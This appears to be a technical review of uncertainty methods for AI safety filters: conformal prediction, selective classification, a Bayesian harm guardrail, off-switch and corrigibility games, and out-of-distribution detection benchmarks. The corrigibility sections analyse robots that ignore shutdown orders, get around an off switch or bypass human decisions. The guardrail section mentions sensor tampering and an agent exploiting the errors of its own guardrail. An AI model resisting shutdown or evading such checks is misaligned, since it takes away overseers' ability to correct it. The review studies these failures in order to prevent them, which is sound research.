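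No method can remove this problem completely without further assumptions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee coverage at each input for every possible distribution unless its intervals are uselessly wide. The calibration data rarely include the exact input at hand, and outcomes at other inputs provide no information about it without some assumption about how outcomes vary between inputs.

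A designer who knows the dangerous group in advance can calibrate on it separately, if there are enough cases. A margin set to the largest of n calibration errors covers a new case with probability n/(n + 1), so four cases can guarantee at most 80% coverage, and a 90% guarantee needs at least nine. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), an audit of predictions about Alzheimer's disease, found that a single margin for everyone gave poor coverage in groups with unusually many large errors, while separate margins gave poor coverage in groups with few calibration patients.

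*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) measured the gap between average coverage and coverage in the worst subgroup under a mild shift. Split conformal intervals covered 89% of cases on average but 79% in the worst subgroup. On three of the datasets, the worst subgroup was the one furthest from the training data. A conformal Gaussian process had a smaller gap, with 94% coverage on average and 90% in the worst subgroup, because its intervals widen away from the training data. Conformal calibration can correct the average width of the intervals, but the underlying score still has to indicate where the model is likely to be wrong.

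### Adjusting the interval after each error

Gibbs and Candès dropped the exchangeability assumption. In their method, adaptive conformal inference, the target error rate α stays fixed, but the setting αₜ used to calculate the interval changes after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a target of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05, a miss lowers the setting by 0.04, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises the setting by 0.01.

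The setting can't drift far. Below 0, the interval is infinitely wide and can't miss, so the setting rises again. Above 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so the setting falls. Because hits and misses move the setting by fixed amounts, keeping it within these limits forces them into roughly the right proportion. After T predictions, whatever process produced the data,

|observed error rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

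With a target error rate of 0.2, a step of 0.05, 100 predictions and a starting setting of 0.2, the bound keeps the observed error rate within 0.85/5 = 0.17 of the target, or between 3% and 37%. The upper end is too pessimistic for this starting value. The setting can fall by at most 0.25 in total, which allows at most five more misses than the target of 20, or 25 in 100.

The bound doesn't limit when the misses occur. Suppose a robot's predictions are nearly perfect for 80 steps on a dry floor, then miss 20 times in a row on a wet one. The error rate is exactly 20%. During the dry stretch, the setting climbs from 0.2 to 1.0 and the intervals shrink to almost nothing, so the robot is less cautious when it reaches the wet floor than when it started. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the standard one because it holds only on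 average over the stream of data.

The method can do much better than its bound. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the daily volatility of stock prices, with a target error rate of 10% and a step of 0.005. Over 500 trading days, about two years, the bound allows coverage to deviate from 90% by 36 percentage points, but it actually deviated by about as much as chance alone would produce. A fixed setting failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Gibbs and Candès examined 12 stocks and showed results for four, which they chose because the fixed setting had clearly failed on them. The adaptive method performed well on all 12.

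This method reveals a wrong model only after the model has made a wrong prediction and the outcome has been observed. In the filter of Cao and Bansal, a robot can compare its prediction with its next camera image, and the safe optimisation method of Zhang and colleagues receives feedback after each trial on whether it was safe. But a doctor may wait years to find out whether a scan that the software cleared contained a cancer.

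### Guaranteed error rates for accepted cases

A filter lets a system act in only some cases, and conformal coverage can be lower in those cases than overall. Suppose a system acts only when its interval is narrow, which happens half the time. If narrow intervals contain the true value 82% of the time and wide ones 98%, coverage is 90% overall but 82% when the system acts.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) instead limits the selective risk, the error rate among accepted cases. The user chooses a maximum error rate and a small probability δ that the guarantee may fail. The algorithm sorts labelled calibration cases by the classifier's confidence and searches for a threshold that accepts as many as possible. For each threshold it tries, it calculates an upper limit on the true error rate from the number of accepted cases and errors among them.

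For example, if a threshold accepts 1,000 calibration cases and none is an error, the upper limit on the true error rate for δ = 0.1% is 0.69%. A classifier with that error rate would have a 0.1% chance of getting all 1,000 right. Trying more thresholds makes it more likely that one looks safe by luck, so the algorithm divides δ by the number it tries.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on CIFAR-10 photos with a network that was 93.5% accurate. For a maximum error rate of 1% and δ = 0.1%, the filter accepted 78.6% of the test images, and the network misclassified 0.92% of those. The confidence score doesn't need to be a correct probability. If the score ranks cases badly, the algorithm rejects more of them or fails to reach the target error rate, and the user can see either problem.

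The proof assumes that calibration and deployment cases are independent draws from the same distribution. A change in the data is harder to see because the algorithm calculated the certified error rate from the calibration cases, so the rate stays the same. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that as shifts became stronger, rejecting low-confidence cases became less effective at isolating the easy ones. The tests included a cancer-detection dataset with images from a different hospital system.

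Some shifts make a filter too cautious instead of causing silent errors. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) calibrated filters on hard questions and then used them on easy ones. The filters answered none of the easy questions, although with calibration on easy questions they could have answered all of them with an error rate of 0.8%.

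*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tries to prepare language models for data shifts by certifying a second threshold on two datasets that differ from the normal data. It applies the stricter of the two thresholds when an input looks unfamiliar. According to the paper, no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts. The risk score also fails on some familiar-looking questions where the model is confident but wrong.

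### A Bayesian bound on the probability of harm

All of these methods learn from labelled errors, which is a poor way to prevent a catastrophe because the first example may be the catastrophe itself. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), later presented at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues try to bound the probability of harm before an AI system acts. Their guardrail uses many theories of how the world works, each with a posterior weight and a probability that the proposed action causes harm.

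Suppose three theories remain:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 0.009 |
| B | 8% | 50% | 0.040 |
| C | 2% | 100% | 0.020 |

The ordinary Bayesian estimate is the sum of the products, 6.9%, so a filter with a 10% threshold would allow the action. Bengio and colleagues instead use a theory that is both plausible and cautious, defined as the one with the largest product. That is theory B, so the estimate is 50% and the guardrail rejects the action.

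Suppose a filter chooses the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. With enough independent observations from a fixed process, that theory's probability of harm is provably at least as high as the real one. This is because the true theory eventually has the largest posterior weight, so any other theory with a larger product must have a higher probability of harm. But the theorem doesn't provide a way to tell when there are enough observations.

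A second result does not require observations to be independent, which they rarely are for an agent whose actions affect what it sees next. The guardrail ranks the theories from highest to lowest weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight of that theory and all those above it. Its estimate is the highest probability of harm among the theories it keeps. With α = 5%, it keeps A and B in the example, so the estimate is again 50%. With α = 1%, it also keeps C, and the estimate is 100%.

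If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then the true theory stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. This is because, when the data come from the true process, the probability that the true theory's posterior weight ever falls below δ times its prior weight is at most δ. As long as the true theory is in the set, the set's highest estimate of the probability of harm is at least the real probability.

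The guarantee can require extreme caution. Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a game with ten possible actions, where an unusually high reward causes an explosion that ends the game. The hidden rewards had 1,024 equally weighted possibilities, so a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost all actions. With intermediate values, it performed much like the ordinary Bayesian average, and with large values it usually underestimated the harm of dangerous actions.

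A low limit on the risk of harm per action can also allow a high total risk over many actions. Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities often failed to prevent an explosion when it allowed up to a 10% risk per action. Taking a 10% risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

Both theorems assume that the true theory is among the candidates and has a prior weight above zero. The game meets this condition by design, so it doesn't test misspecification. The earlier example of straight lines fitted to y = x² shows what can happen when the condition fails. Suppose an outcome above 2 counts as harm. After 10,000 observations, every line with appreciable weight gives a probability of harm below one in a million at x = 2, where harm is practically certain.

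Bengio and colleagues point out that if the true theory is missing, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to it in KL divergence. The guardrail then bounds the probability of harm under those theories, and the real probability can be far higher. The posterior weights don't reveal this because they compare the theories only with each other. A simple check on new data from the training range may not reveal it either.

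Data may also fail to distinguish two theories of harm. One might predict when harm occurs, and the other might predict when the system's sensors record harm. As long as the sensors work, both fit the data equally well. Bengio and colleagues show that a small enough α is likely to keep both in the set. If the theory that predicts actual harm counts tampering with the sensors as harmful, the guardrail could block the first attempt to tamper with them.

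They describe six open problems. Some simple theories may label harmless actions harmful no matter how much data arrives, so the guardrail needs a limit on overcaution. Estimating the posterior and searching it for a cautious theory both take a lot of computation, and they hope to train neural networks for these tasks. Complete theories of the world are too large to use, so they would like bounds that work with partial explanations. This could remove the need for one theory that is correct about everything, and is their closest answer to misspecification. Someone must also turn an ordinary-language description of harm into probabilities. Any neural network that estimates the bound will make errors, and an agent might learn to propose actions that exploit them.

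### A robot that defers because it is unsure what people want

In all these methods, an engineer imposes the rule for stopping. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot's own objective would favour letting a human switch it off. The robot's goal is to maximise the value U of its action to a human, but only the human knows U. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

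If the human always decides correctly, waiting for their decision is never worse than the alternatives, because the human blocks exactly the actions with negative value. Suppose an action is worth 10 with probability 90% and −50 with probability 10%. Acting immediately is worth 4 on average, and waiting is worth 9. The difference disappears if the robot is certain that the action is good.

Human mistakes change the result. The table assumes that the human makes the wrong decision 10% of the time.

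| Robot's estimated probability of harm | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0 | 7.6 | Wait |
| 5% | 7.0 | 8.3 | Wait |
| 2% | 8.8 | 8.7 | Act |
| 1% | 9.4 | 8.9 | Act |

The robot therefore behaves like any uncertainty-triggered filter, with a threshold of about 2.2%. If the real probability of harm is 10% but the robot estimates 1%, it acts without asking and averages 4.0, whereas waiting would have averaged 7.6.

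Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct, while one with too little confidence will be ineffective. They also think a robot should sometimes not defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends their analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a misspecified model to future work.

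### When the model of preferences is wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and infers from them how much the human cares about each feature of an action. The robot then does what seems best for the human, which may differ from the latest order. If its model is correct, this robot does better on average than one that always obeys, because it can recognise the human's mistakes.

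A missing feature makes the robot too disobedient. Suppose three routes take 10, 20 and 30 minutes, and the human orders the second because it avoids a school. If the robot's model includes only travel time, a preference for short trips favours the first route and a preference for long trips favours the third. Neither favours the second, so the robot treats the order as a mistake every time. In simulations, robots with missing features could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than they needed to be but still did better than one that always obeyed.

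Milli and colleagues also found a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys its first few orders, ten in their simulation, and checks how many of them its model could explain individually. If many cannot be explained this way, the robot keeps obeying. This improved the results when features were missing and did not worsen them otherwise. The check relies on estimating preferences by maximum likelihood, which makes the robot follow a first order whenever any preference in the model could justify it.

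*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example that this check would miss. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, and an AI system is incorrigible if it does not let people correct it or switch it off. In the example, the robot's software treats a good action and a bad action as the same one. The human always orders the good action, and the robot predicts every order correctly. After the trial period, it performs the bad action each time. If the good action is shutting down, the robot ignores every order to shut down.

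Carey also shows that a robot can be correctly uncertain about a human's preferences and still refuse to defer. In the example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the robot calculate 54 instead of −50. The risky action then looks better to the robot whatever the human prefers, so no order can change its choice. In 5% of all cases, the human loses 50, which makes the expected value of using the robot negative.

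If engineers program the robot to obey its off switch unconditionally, the human can achieve an expected value of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can ignore or get around the switch, the expected value becomes negative again.

### Replies and remaining assumptions

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the Alignment Forum, accepts that misspecification is a problem but replies that every method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. This is true, but it is less convincing for an off switch than for other components because, as Carey argues, people need the switch when the rest of the system has already failed. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the robot's model of preferences is wrong.

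Another reply, in the discussion *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, is that deference may not matter if the robot's probabilities are right, because a robot that correctly understands what people want could refuse to shut down and still act in their interest. But whether the probabilities are right is the point in question, and the commenter has little confidence that an efficient algorithm could approximate a prior that includes the truth. More observation doesn't necessarily help either. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if an order is optimal under two different goals, it can't make a robot certain which goal is right, even if the human never makes mistakes.

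A robot can lose its incentive to defer even when all its probabilities are correct. In the first example above, waiting was worth 9 and acting 4, so the robot would stop asking if each question reduced its payoff by more than 5. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, credit Freedman and Gleave with showing that the original results hold only if asking for human feedback doesn't reduce the payoff.

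Garber and colleagues removed a different assumption, that the human knows everything the robot knows. In their example, an assistant can see whether some code is written for an old or a new operating system, but only the human knows which system the computer has. Running the old code on the new system does little damage, but running the new code on the old system crashes the computer. Always asking the human gives an average payoff of 1, while running the old code immediately and asking only about the new code gives 1.75. The best policy therefore bypasses the human half the time, even though the human is perfectly rational. In some games, giving the human more information makes the assistant defer less.

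In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives the system a goal of deferring to humans that is separate from its calculation of preferences and always outweighs its reward for completing the task. Nayebi proves that such a system is corrigible in a single round of Garber and colleagues' game. A wrong model of preferences would then no longer remove the incentive to defer. The system would still have to recognise an order to stop, so a fault like the confusion of two actions that Carey describes could keep it from deferring.

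## Benchmark experiments on out-of-distribution detection

Conformal guarantees hold only while new cases resemble the calibration cases. A designer could add a detector that recognises inputs unlike the training data (out-of-distribution, or OOD, inputs) and defers on them. Researchers have tested many such detectors, mostly on images. Some that do well on average still miss a large share of OOD inputs at the thresholds a filter would need.

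### How the experiments work

Researchers usually train a classifier on one dataset, such as CIFAR-10, which contains small photos of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. They then mix new CIFAR-10 photos with images from another dataset, such as the house numbers in SVHN, and compute a score for every image. The simplest score is the classifier's highest class probability, and researchers treat a low value as a sign that the image is out-of-distribution (OOD). Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) write in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this score is still highly competitive with later methods.

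Most papers report two numbers, AUROC and FPR@95. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the detector scores a random OOD image as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The FPR@95 (false-positive rate at 95%) is the share of OOD images that pass when the threshold lets 95% of familiar images pass. A "positive" here is an image that the detector accepts as familiar, so for a safety filter, the FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs missed at a 5% false-alarm rate.

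A high AUROC can hide many missed cases because it averages over all thresholds, including some that would stop the system constantly. Suppose the scores of familiar and OOD inputs follow normal distributions with equal spread, and the OOD mean is d standard deviations higher. The difference between two such scores has mean d and standard deviation √2, so

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to d = 2.33. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold lies 1.64 standard deviations above the familiar mean, which is 0.68 below the OOD mean, and 25% of OOD inputs fall below it. For a 1% rate, the threshold lies exactly at the OOD mean, so the detector misses half.

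| AUROC | OOD inputs missed at 5% false alarms | OOD inputs missed at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 57% | 81% |
| 0.95 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 17% |

Even a 1% false-alarm rate is too high for some systems. At that rate, a robot that checks ten camera images a second and stops at every alarm would stop for a false alarm every ten seconds on average. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector with an AUROC of 0.95 would miss 78% of OOD inputs.

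### Classifiers that grow confident far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for ReLU networks, a common type of classifier, confidence rises as inputs move away from the training data. A ReLU network passes its intermediate values through the function max(0, t), which divides the input space into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the score for class k is a linear function, vₖ·x + aₖ.

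When an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, it eventually enters one region and stays there, because the regions are convex and finite in number. The class scores are then α vₖ·x + aₖ, so the leading class's margin over the others grows linearly with α, and its probability approaches 1. With two classes and a margin that grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, the probability is 73% at distance 2 and 99.3% at distance 10. The theorem covers almost every direction and requires only that no two classes have identical slopes vₖ within a region. Temperature scaling, a calibration method that divides all the scores by a constant, changes only the distance at which the probability gets close to 1.

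Pixel values have a limited range, so no real image is arbitrarily far from the training data. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up random noise until a CIFAR-10 classifier was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1. They then moved the pixel values back into the valid range, and the classifier was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the resulting images.

They also trained classifiers to be unsure about noise, including noise adjusted to raise the classifier's confidence. The table shows the results for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 contains photos of other kinds of objects in the same style.

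| OOD images | AUROC, standard training | Missed at 5% false alarms | AUROC, trained with noise | Missed at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.827 | 81.8% | 1.000 | 0% |
| House numbers | 0.850 | 78.3% | 0.981 | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 71.5% | 0.852 | 71.1% |
| Classrooms | 0.872 | 66.7% | 0.858 | 67.7% |

Training with noise solved the problem for noise and nearly solved it for house numbers, but made no real difference for photos that resemble the training data. With standard training, the detector missed 78% of house numbers. Normally distributed scores with the same AUROC would give a miss rate of 57%, so the example based on normal distributions is not especially pessimistic.

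*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding an extra class to the network, whose probability provably dominates the others far from the training data. The guarantee applies to very distant inputs, so it doesn't help with photos like those in CIFAR-100.

### Density models that rate unfamiliar images as likelier

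A density model might seem better suited to the task than a classifier because it learns how probable each input is under the training distribution. The filter could then reject improbable inputs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* with Glow, a density model for images. They measured density in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean higher density.

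A density model trained on CIFAR-10 gave an average of 3.46 bits per pixel value for new CIFAR-10 photos and 2.39 for house numbers, where fewer bits mean higher density. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. Similarly, a model trained on clothing images gave 2.96 bits for new clothing images and 1.83 for handwritten digits. Two other types of density model showed the same pattern. A filter that rejects low-density images would therefore reject the familiar images first.

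The failure occurs in only one direction. A model trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 photos a higher density than house numbers. For a restricted version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues could explain the gap using the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model.

An input can also have high density without being typical. A standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 55 units from it. An input at the centre would pass any density threshold despite being unlike nearly all samples.

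Li and colleagues give a simple example in which a better density model is a worse detector. Familiar inputs are normal with mean 0, OOD inputs are normal with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The correct density model for familiar inputs has an AUROC of 0.86 because it flags inputs in both tails. A model with its mean far to the left fits the data badly, but it assigns lower density to inputs further right, so its AUROC is 0.92. If the OOD inputs had mean −2 instead, this model's AUROC would be 0.08. The best score depends on the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x), and training on familiar data provides only the denominator.

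### Bayesian networks depend on their priors

A Bayesian neural network has a posterior over its weights, and many researchers expected networks drawn from this posterior to disagree about out-of-distribution inputs. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) shows that even exact Bayesian inference doesn't guarantee this disagreement. Suppose a model contains only two functions, g and h, which differ everywhere, and the data come from g. After enough observations, the posterior settles on g, and the uncertainty disappears everywhere, even far from the data. Uncertainty stays high far from the data only if the prior includes functions that agree on the data and disagree elsewhere.

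In the limit of infinite width, a Bayesian network becomes a Gaussian process whose kernel follows from the architecture, so D'Angelo and Henning could calculate its posterior exactly. With a squared exponential kernel, the prior variance is the same everywhere and observations reduce uncertainty only nearby, so the uncertainty roughly shows where data are missing. The kernel of a ReLU network has neither property. Its prior variance grows with distance from the origin, so an input near the origin starts with low uncertainty even if there are no data nearby.

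One experiment tested a wide ReLU network on pairs of handwritten digits. The most uncertain digit in the test set had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain picture of clothing, so no threshold separates the two groups perfectly. Because this compares only the extremes, it doesn't show how often a digit gets higher uncertainty than a picture of clothing. In small examples, networks of ordinary width behaved much like infinitely wide ones.

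A prior that improves predictions can make out-of-distribution detection worse. D'Angelo and Henning fitted data from a periodic function. A periodic kernel roughly halved the squared test error compared with the squared exponential kernel, from 0.029 to 0.014, but the model stayed confident far outside the data. This confidence is justified, and deferring is unnecessary, if the function is periodic everywhere. But the same training data could come from a function whose pattern stops at the edge of the data, and then the system would make silent errors beyond it.

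### Too much confidence between clusters of data

Approximations to exact inference can remove uncertainty that the exact posterior would have. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) analysed two popular approximations in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*. The mean-field approximation treats all the weights as independent. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units and measures how much the predictions vary.

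A network with one hidden layer outputs a weighted sum of its hidden units, Σ wᵢhᵢ(x) + b, where hᵢ(x) is a linear function cut off at zero. If only the output weights vary, and they do so independently, the variance of the output is

Σ Var(wᵢ) hᵢ(x)² + Var(b)

Each hᵢ² is zero on one side and curves upwards on the other, so the sum is convex. The variance at any point between two inputs therefore cannot exceed the larger of the variances at those inputs. This proves the result for dropout in its usual form, with no inputs switched off. In the mean-field approximation, the first layer's weights vary too, and Foong and colleagues prove a slightly weaker bound for certain lines through the input space, where the variance between two inputs is at most the sum of the variances at both.

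Suppose a network is trained on two separate clusters of data and has a variance of 0.01 at each. The correct variance somewhere between them might be 1. Dropout can give at most 0.01 there, and the mean-field approximation can give at most 0.02 on the lines the theorem covers. A better prior or longer training can't help, because the limit comes from the form of the approximation.

Networks with two or more hidden layers can in principle represent any pattern of variance, but training may not find the right one. In tests with deeper networks, both approximations often underestimated the standard deviation between the clusters by about a factor of ten.

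Such errors can also misdirect data collection. Using a dataset about ship engines, Foong and colleagues added the example with the highest variance to the training set in each of 50 rounds. With exact inference in a very wide network, this reduced the error to 0.04, compared with 0.12 for random choices. With the mean-field approximation and one hidden layer, the error was 0.94, compared with 0.15 for random choices. The approximation never selected examples from several clusters in the middle of the data because its variance there was low.

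An ordinary test set would not reveal this problem. In *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), Foong, Li and colleagues sorted each dataset by one input and held out the middle third for testing. The mean-field approximation did well on random test sets but failed catastrophically on the middle thirds of two datasets. The linearised Laplace approximation, an older method, also did well on the random sets and did not fail catastrophically on any of the middle thirds.

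### When Bayesian averaging makes predictions worse

A more accurate posterior isn't always safer. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) sampled the posterior using a slow but accurate method. The resulting Bayesian average was over 5 percentage points more accurate than a single network on ordinary CIFAR-10 photos, but on heavily pixelated versions its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the single network.

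They explain this with handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are always black and so have value zero. The weights attached to those pixels never affect a training prediction, so the data provide no information about them and their posterior equals their prior. If a test image has noise in the corners, each network in the average multiplies this noise by random weights. Standard training with a penalty on large weights sets the unused weights to zero, so the single network ignores the corners. The same happens for any linear combination of pixels that is constant in the training data.

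The posterior was too narrow in the straight-line example, but here it remains too wide in some directions. Excess width may be less dangerous for a safety filter, because networks with different random weights will tend to give different predictions for a noisy image, and the filter can then defer. The single network is more accurate, but its output might not show that the corners have changed.

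The same trade-off affects deep ensembles. A penalty on large weights shrinks the random starting values that cause the disagreement in Young's linear theorem. This makes the ensemble more robust to harmless noise but also less likely to disagree when the change matters. Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior with little variance in the unused directions. It made the Bayesian networks considerably more accurate on shifted images and should also reduce disagreement in those directions.

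### From the 2019 comparison to recent models

Ovadia and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of these methods under distribution shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths to photos from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and also tested text and advertising data. All methods became less accurate and less calibrated as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling gave well-calibrated probabilities on ordinary test photos, but its calibration error rose sharply on distorted ones.

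Deep ensembles had the best accuracy and calibration on the strongly distorted photos, and five members gave most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals on medium to strong distortions, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from their size alone. These results are a good reason to choose an ensemble over a single network. But the ensembles' calibration still worsened under strong distortion, and, as Jiménez and colleagues argue, disagreement among members does not reflect any bias they share.

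Results also varied between datasets. On handwritten digits, a mean-field Bayesian network was the least accurate method on ordinary images but the most reliable on strongly rotated or shifted ones. When Ovadia and colleagues replaced the digits with letters, most methods confidently classified the letters as digits.

More recent benchmarks separate inputs by how unfamiliar they are. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) describes how OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, separates near-OOD images, which resemble the training classes in meaning or appearance, from far-OOD images, which differ more. For a car's camera, an unknown type of vehicle would be near-OOD and a page of text far-OOD. Near-OOD inputs probably matter more for safety because a deployed system is more likely to meet them.

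Near-OOD cases are also harder to test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes an OOD detector for documents whose AUROC was only 0.326, far worse than guessing. The test had used one of the classifier's training classes as the "OOD" class. Retraining the classifier without that class raised the AUROC to 0.911. The researchers then checked 24 standard dataset pairs and found no such leak, so the mistake is a risk mainly for people who build their own near-OOD test by relabelling a class.

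Li and colleagues tested out-of-distribution detection on ImageNet with 14 classifiers of various designs. With scores based on the class probabilities or the values used to compute them, the average FPR@95 was over 60%. Detection was also poor for a text model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The model was 96.3% accurate on its own dataset, but at a 5% false-alarm rate, its uncertainty scores failed to flag more than 92% of examples from each of two other datasets.

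OOD detection improves only slowly as pretrained models get larger. Li and colleagues tested the largest version of DINOv2, an image model trained on internet-scale data. They trained a linear classifier on its features, the internal numbers from which a classifier computes class scores, using images labelled as familiar or OOD, though a real detector has no such labels. Even so, this classifier's AUROC on near-OOD images was more than 5 percentage points below perfect, and the best practical detector did worse.

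*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that scale makes detection possible without labels or further training. It uses features from DINOv3, a newer model, and its tests include two difficult near-OOD datasets.

Researchers also use language models to guess which OOD objects a detector might encounter. In *Vision Also You Need* (2026), a language model and a vision-language model propose labels for such objects, which a detector can compare with the familiar labels. This could help a detector recognise more kinds of OOD input, but someone or some model must still name the right kind of object in advance.

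A model trained on most of the internet may encounter few completely unfamiliar images, but it can still be wrong about unusual ones. *OODBench* (2026) tested ten leading vision-language models and found that all were much less accurate on its hard out-of-distribution images than on ordinary ones. Several scored below the 50% expected from random guessing. The benchmark doesn't test whether these errors can be detected, so a filter might still have caught some of them.

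### Do these detectors measure the right thing?

Li and colleagues argue that better scores and larger models won't solve the problem because most detectors don't measure whether an input came from a different distribution. Detectors based on class probabilities measure how unsure the classifier is about which of its labels to assign, and detectors based on features measure how far an input's internal representation is from those of the training data.

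A classifier trained only on cats and dogs learns features that distinguish them. If an airplane shares some of the dog features, the classifier can confidently label it a dog. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped. A standard distance measure separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537.

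Uncertainty-based filters can also mistake in-distribution images for OOD ones. Many ImageNet photos show several objects, so more than one label could be correct and the classifier's uncertainty is justified. When Li and colleagues tested how well uncertainty separated such photos from OOD images, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

They tested several common repairs:

- They chose the features that best separated familiar images from a particular OOD dataset. This improved the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but features chosen for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.
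- They added an "anything else" class to a classifier for keyboards and porcupines and trained it on cups and skyscrapers. It then recognised bottles and cans as OOD, but often not hamsters and mice.
- They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be unsure about a large set of other images. Detection improved on most OOD datasets, but accuracy on distorted photos of familiar objects fell by over 10%.

Part of the criticism applies less to a safety filter than to a pure novelty detector. A photo with several possible labels is familiar, but a system that must give one answer may be right to defer on it. Label uncertainty is closer than novelty to what a filter needs to detect. The airplane that looks like a dog is a problem for both the filter and the novelty detector, because the classifier is wrong and confident.

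Li and colleagues also call part of the error irreducible because their linear classifier couldn't separate the two groups even with labels. That claim is too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one can't, and earlier layers may contain information missing from the last one. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) combines several layers. Still, a practical detector has no labelled OOD data, so it will usually do worse than one that has it.

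One argument against using epistemic uncertainty to detect OOD inputs is that it vanishes with unlimited familiar data, although OOD inputs still exist. This is true when the data determine all the model's parameters, as in D'Angelo and Henning's example with two functions, but not in general. In the example of Izmailov and colleagues, the weights for the black corner pixels keep their full prior spread however many digits the network is trained on. Epistemic uncertainty also remains in Young's example with two regions. Whether the uncertainty a filter needs remains depends on the prior and the approximation, which engineers usually choose for accuracy or convenience.

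### Novel inputs and wrong predictions

Even a perfect novelty detector would miss many of a classifier's errors. Hein and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 classifier was wrong on 8.9% of ordinary test photos. Suppose it receives 900 such photos and 100 images of house numbers. It would misclassify about 80 of the photos and all 100 house numbers, since none of its labels fits them. A detector with an AUROC of 1 would remove the house numbers but leave the 80 errors on the photos.

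The designer could at least measure errors like those 80 before deployment. A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes is worse. Suppose a shadow on a chest X-ray indicates a serious disease in 2% of patients, and software trained on these patients sends them home. A new infection then spreads, and the same shadow now indicates serious disease in 30% of patients, although the X-rays look exactly as before.

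A score that depends only on the image is also the same as before, so its AUROC for distinguishing X-rays taken before the outbreak from those taken after it is exactly 0.5. Improving the detector cannot change this, whether it uses class probabilities, densities, feature distances or ensemble disagreement. To tell them apart, the filter would need either another input, such as a blood test, or feedback about what happened to the patients.

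| | Prediction still right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Normal operation | An input-only score gives no warning of a changed outcome |
| Novel input | The filter may stop the system needlessly | The case that OOD benchmarks test |

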